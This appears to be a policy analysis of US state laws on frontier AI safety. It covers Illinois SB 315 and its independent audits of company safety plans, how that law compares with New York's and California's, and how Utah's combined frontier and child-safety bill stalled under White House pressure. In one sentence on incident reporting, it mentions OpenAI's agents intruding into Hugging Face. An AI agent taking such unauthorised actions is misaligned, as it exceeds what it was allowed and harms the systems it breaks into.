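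| Illinois HB 3506 | Had not become law when SB 315 passed | None known |
| Utah HB 286 | The House put it on hold in February 2026 and never voted on it | Federal concerns about national security |
| Illinois SB 315 | Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 | – |

The table almost certainly leaves out failed bills, which would make its success rate of three in five too high. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in February that Republican-led states across the country were pursuing AI transparency measures, and a bill that fails in committee gets much less attention than a new law. Fewer than 12 percent of all state AI bills introduced in 2025 became law, and adding twenty failures to the table would bring its rate down to 12 percent. The cases are therefore more useful for seeing why bills passed or failed than for estimating how often they did.

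Illinois's HB 3506, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, provides little evidence about whether child-safety politics displaced frontier safety bills, because legislators may simply have moved on to SB 315.

### What Illinois took from New York and California

SB 315 became law unusually quickly. It had been before the Illinois Senate since January 2025, but senators replaced its entire contents in May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. Supporters announced the new version on 13 May, and the Senate passed it 52 to 5 eight days later, as Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) reported. The House vote was unanimous, and the bill had cleared both chambers by 29 May, 16 days after the new version was announced, compared with more than three months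 for RAISE.

Illinois could move fast because most of the text already existed. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* combines provisions from both earlier laws:

| Provision in SB 315 | Closest model |
|---|---|
| Compute and revenue thresholds, catastrophic risk, reportable incidents | California's law, which New York also copied |
| A safety plan describing how the company "approaches" risks | California |
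| Whistleblower protection and an anonymous internal channel | California |
| 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents | New York |
| Penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million | New York |
| Disclosure of owners, and fees to pay for administration | New York |
| Annual independent audit | Neither law |

Illinois's audit requirement closely resembles the one in the RAISE bill that Gounardes introduced in March 2025, including the assessment of internal controls and the auditor's signature. New York's sponsors dropped the requirement before the June vote, and Illinois enacted its version a year later. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) wrongly reported that New York's law requires a single audit. Neither New York nor California requires any, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out.

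The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as the RAISE Act, but the safety plans and audits do not start until 2028. The audits are a stronger check on companies than the RAISE Act provides, but Illinois will get the safety plans a year later than New York.

### How the audits will work

From 1 January 2028, Bigco, a hypothetical developer with $3 billion in annual revenue, must hire an outside auditor every year. A company that crosses the $500 million revenue threshold after that date has 90 days from when it becomes a large developer before the audit requirement applies. If Newlab, another hypothetical company, crossed the threshold during 2028, it would become a large developer on 1 January 2029, and the requirement would apply from 1 April.

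Bigco chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. Bigco must give the auditor all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. To protect secrets, Bigco can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking.

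If Bigco broke its promise to have two outside teams test any model capable of expert-level help with pathogens, New York's Attorney General might not find out unless an employee told her. In Illinois, the auditor can compare the plan with Bigco's internal records and must describe any material deviation and the company's reasons for it. Bigco then has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report, and to send that copy to the state's Attorney General and emergency management agency.

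But the auditor checks only whether Bigco has substantially complied with its duties on safety plans and disclosure. If the plan had promised only to consider outside tests, the auditor would have nothing to criticise. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) accurately describes the audits as confirming that companies meet their own standards, so an auditor could approve a company whose standards were far too low.

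The law also entitles state officials only to a version of the report "with redactions" by Bigco, whereas New York's June 2025 text would have let officials see safety plans with almost nothing removed. Bigco can be fined for failing to hire an auditor but not for a critical audit alone, though such an audit would help the Attorney General sue the company for breaking its safety plan.

Another problem is who should do the audits. The Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, said in committee that nothing in an early version would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Amendments added the rules on competence, but TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, still objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. This objection is reasonable for an audit of whether a model is safe, but weaker for an audit of whether a company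 did what it promised. Even that can be hard to judge if the promise is vague.

California legislators had considered the supply of auditors in separate bills. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state, and SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, who could then use the certificate as a defence in some lawsuits. Neither version required frontier developers to address catastrophic risk, so the bills are poor evidence of whether frontier safety bills survive. They are more relevant as possible support for laws like the one in Illinois, which needs credible auditors by 2028.

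### Support from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for SB 315, and Anthropic sent representatives to the signing. OpenAI's endorsement, quoted in Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, called the bill "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country." On the day the House passed the bill, OpenAI published a company framework designed to meet the requirements of all three states.

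The companies' support is more informative in Illinois than in New York, because in Illinois they accepted a new and potentially expensive duty, while the New York law they praised mostly repeated California's. But they may have expected to face audits anyway, or preferred a state law they could influence. Anthropic recommended amendments, as did the emergency management agency, Senate Republicans and Secure AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation.

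The main opposition on record came from TechNet and the American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz that had also fought RAISE. The network's executive director, Jeremy Kudon, argued that audits would force start-ups to spend scarce money on lawyers and lobbyists. But the audits apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. In response to this point, Kudon said that $500 million "is actually not that much money" in a fast-growing industry.

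He also complained that Illinois had departed from an understanding that three states would follow the same framework. Hochul had cited the goal of matching California to justify removing provisions from RAISE. The same goal did not stop Illinois from adding to the framework, perhaps because the sponsors changed almost nothing else and gave companies until 2028 to comply.

Events may have helped too. The House sponsor, Daniel Didech, cited an attack on a water utility involving AI, and Mythos, a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release to the public because it could be used as a cyberweapon. Scott Wisor of Secure AI testified that three leading companies had reported that their models could meaningfully help build a biological weapon. A year earlier, a New York Assembly member had said he did not "see deaths" from AI. By 2026, legislators could more easily answer him without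 mentioning children.

SB 315 contains no child-safety duties. It was one of eight bills in a package, so it could have competed with the others for attention, but legislators added a major requirement to it and passed it almost without dissent.

### Utah's combined bill

Doug Fiefia's HB 286 combined frontier safety and child safety. Under the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), developers with a frontier model and at least $500 million in annual revenue needed a public safety plan covering catastrophic risk. If they also ran a chatbot that had at least a million monthly users and that minors were likely to use, they needed a child protection plan as well.

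The child protection plan had to explain how the company assessed and reduced the risk that its chatbot would seriously harm a minor. The company had to treat the chatbot's behaviour as a child safety risk if a person who said the same things would be intentionally or recklessly causing death, injury or severe emotional distress.

Most of the other duties covered both subjects. The company had to publish summaries of its risk assessments before releasing a model and to report incidents to the state's AI office within 15 days. The penalties matched New York's.

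Fiefia did not weaken the bill's frontier provisions to accommodate its child-safety provisions. In one respect, the frontier provisions were stronger than any of the three enacted laws. Developers would have had to report stolen model weights even if the theft injured nobody, and any loss of control that showed materially increased catastrophic risk. Under that wording, OpenAI would have found it much harder to argue that it did not have to report its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face.

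Fiefia used a child's death to argue for the whole bill. Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) reports that he told the House about Adam Raine and claimed that the chatbot's developer had rushed its release to beat a competitor and had not followed its own safety protocols. If he was right, the case supports more than a chatbot law, because a company that ignores its safety protocols to release a product sooner could do the same with a model that helps people make pathogens.

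### How the White House stopped it

The bill's progress through the House, as recorded by PRIA (2026), a legislation tracker, and the Better Utah Institute, an advocacy group, overlapped with pressure from Washington:

- 27 January 2026: A House committee approves the bill by 8 votes to 0, with two members absent or not voting, according to the Utah House of Representatives (2026).
- Early February: White House officials begin urging Fiefia not to move the bill forward.
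- 5 February: The House "circles" the bill, which keeps it on the calendar without a vote. The Republican majority leader, Casey Snider, proposes this.
- 12 February: The White House sends its memo to the Senate's majority leader.
- 3 March: The bill goes back to the House Rules Committee.
- 6 March: The House files it with other bills that have not passed.

The bill never reached the Senate, although Broadband Breakfast says it died there. The dates also cast some doubt on the usual account that the memo stopped the bill. Utah Public Radio put the memo a few days before the hold, but the House had already circled the bill a week earlier. Axios reported on 15 February that the private conversations had been going on for two weeks, so they may have caused the hold, but they could also have started after it.

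Either way, the White House probably kept the bill from being revived. The White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) is a single sentence that gives no legal argument and suggests no changes. One of Axios' sources said an official had told Fiefia that nothing he could do would make the official happy. Cabrera (2026) reported in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill* that House Speaker Mike Schultz then said he understood the administration's concerns about a state writing rules that touched on national security.

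The Senate sponsor, Michael McKell, also mentioned national security but did not explain the concern when asked, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026). The basis for that concern is hard to find in the bill, which excluded lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk and let companies redact anything that would endanger national security.

The evidence for each possible cause is uneven:

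| Possible cause | Evidence in Utah |
|---|---|
| Federal pressure | Strong: repeated conversations, a written memo and the speaker's own explanation |
| Party control | Moderate: Republican leaders had a political reason to avoid a fight with a Republican president |
| Industry opposition | Little direct evidence, though the administration's policy matched what many AI investors wanted |
| Cost | None: the bill appropriated no money, and no leader cited its cost |
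| Competition from child-safety bills | Weak: the speaker preferred a chatbot bill, but not because time was short |

### The chatbot bill that also failed

Fiefia had also written that chatbot bill, HB 438. It would have required hourly reminders to minors that they were not talking to a human, and banned companion chatbots from promoting suicide or sexual behaviour to them. Schultz said in February that the House would "for sure" move forward with it while continuing to study HB 286.

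Of these cases, this one comes closest to displacement, because a legislative leader set aside a frontier safety bill and advanced a child-safety bill by the same sponsor. But Fiefia had introduced HB 438 before the House put HB 286 on hold, so he did not write it as a fallback. Schultz said he treated the bills differently because of national security, and there is no evidence that he would have revived HB 286 if the chatbot bill had not existed.

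HB 438, the child-safety bill that Utah's leaders may have wanted in place of the frontier safety bill, also failed. The House passed it by 68 votes to 1 on 20 February, but the Senate rejected it by 15 votes to 12 on 5 March, according to PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026).

### Whether combining the subjects helped

Concern about child safety won HB 286 allies. ParentsRISE!, a group that includes parents who have lost children to online harms, wrote to the governor and legislative leaders in support. It called the bill "the bare minimum" and criticised federal officials for trying to kill it without meeting affected families. Bereaved parents had made a similar appeal for RAISE in New York, although RAISE had no child protection plan. Frontier safety bills can apparently win such support without child-safety provisions.

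Combining child-safety and frontier provisions did not protect HB 286 from the White House. Mintz's *White House AI Policy Update* (2026) noted that the administration opposed the bill even though Trump's executive order had hinted at an exemption for child-safety laws. Federal officials did not offer Fiefia the option of dropping the public safety plan and keeping the child protection plan. The combination hurt the child-safety provisions more than the frontier ones. A frontier safety bill on its own would almost certainly have met the same opposition, whereas HB 438 passed the House without any known objection from Washington.

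Combining the subjects also made it easier to defend one half of the bill and overlook the other. KUER called HB 286 an "AI child safety bill". When Governor Spencer Cox, a Republican, objected to federal interference, he distinguished companies developing models to compete with China from companies "selling sexualized chatbots to kids in my state", and promised to get involved in the second case. His argument strongly supports the bill's child protection plan but offers little support for its public safety plan.

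The Conservative Ladies of America objected to the child-safety half of the bill in *Why the White House Wants Utah's AI Transparency Bill Dead*, warning that companies would have to verify users' ages, which could lead to digital identity systems. The bill did not require age checks, but a company might have used them to help show that it protected minors. There is no sign that this argument changed any votes.

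One combined bill is too few to say whether combining generally helps. In Utah it seems to have widened support without changing the result.

### Laws that depend on one another

New York copied most of its law from California, and Illinois copied from both, so the three enacted laws are not independent tests. Once OpenAI and Anthropic had to follow California's SB 53, a similar law elsewhere added little to their burden and might make a single national standard more likely. California's success therefore improved the chances of the next two bills.

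Copying laws can also spread their weaknesses. California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident, which excludes model-weight thefts that have not yet hurt anyone, is now law in all three states. Jon Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Capitol News Illinois that modest standards could either lead to stronger ones or become locked in. The Illinois audit supports the first outcome, and the repeated incident definition supports the second.

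The three states are also unusual. They have about 20 percent of the US population but, by their lawmakers' estimate, about 40 percent of the country's AI market, so developers can hardly avoid them. All three have Democratic governors and legislatures. At the signing, Pritzker accused Congress and the president of being captive to special interests, so a one-sentence memo from the White House would probably not have stopped him.

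Utah is both smaller and Republican, and comparing a single state cannot separate those two explanations. But Republican legislators do not seem to object to frontier safety bills as such. Democrats hold 40 of the 59 seats in the Illinois Senate, so at least 12 Republicans must have voted for SB 315. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) later explained the law to constituents without attacking it. In Utah, the committee vote was unanimous, and the bill ran into difficulty when Republican leaders had to choose between it and the administration.

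Fiefia told the December panel that he would reintroduce the bill in the coming session, according to Keith, who reported that it would again cover safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblowers. It is not clear whether it will keep the child protection plan. Utah lawmakers are also considering mandatory audits, which Fiefia thinks the public supports, but they want to avoid both expanding government and letting companies pick friendly auditors.

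He will be in a somewhat stronger position, having won his state Senate primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5 percent against a sitting Republican senator. In September, Cox called for whistleblower protection and mandatory safety reports, two of the main provisions in HB 286. However, *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection* (Gehrke, 2026) describes Cox as asking Congress to set national rules. President Trump was meanwhile calling concerns about AI a "HOAX", so Utah's leaders may face the same pressure in 2027.
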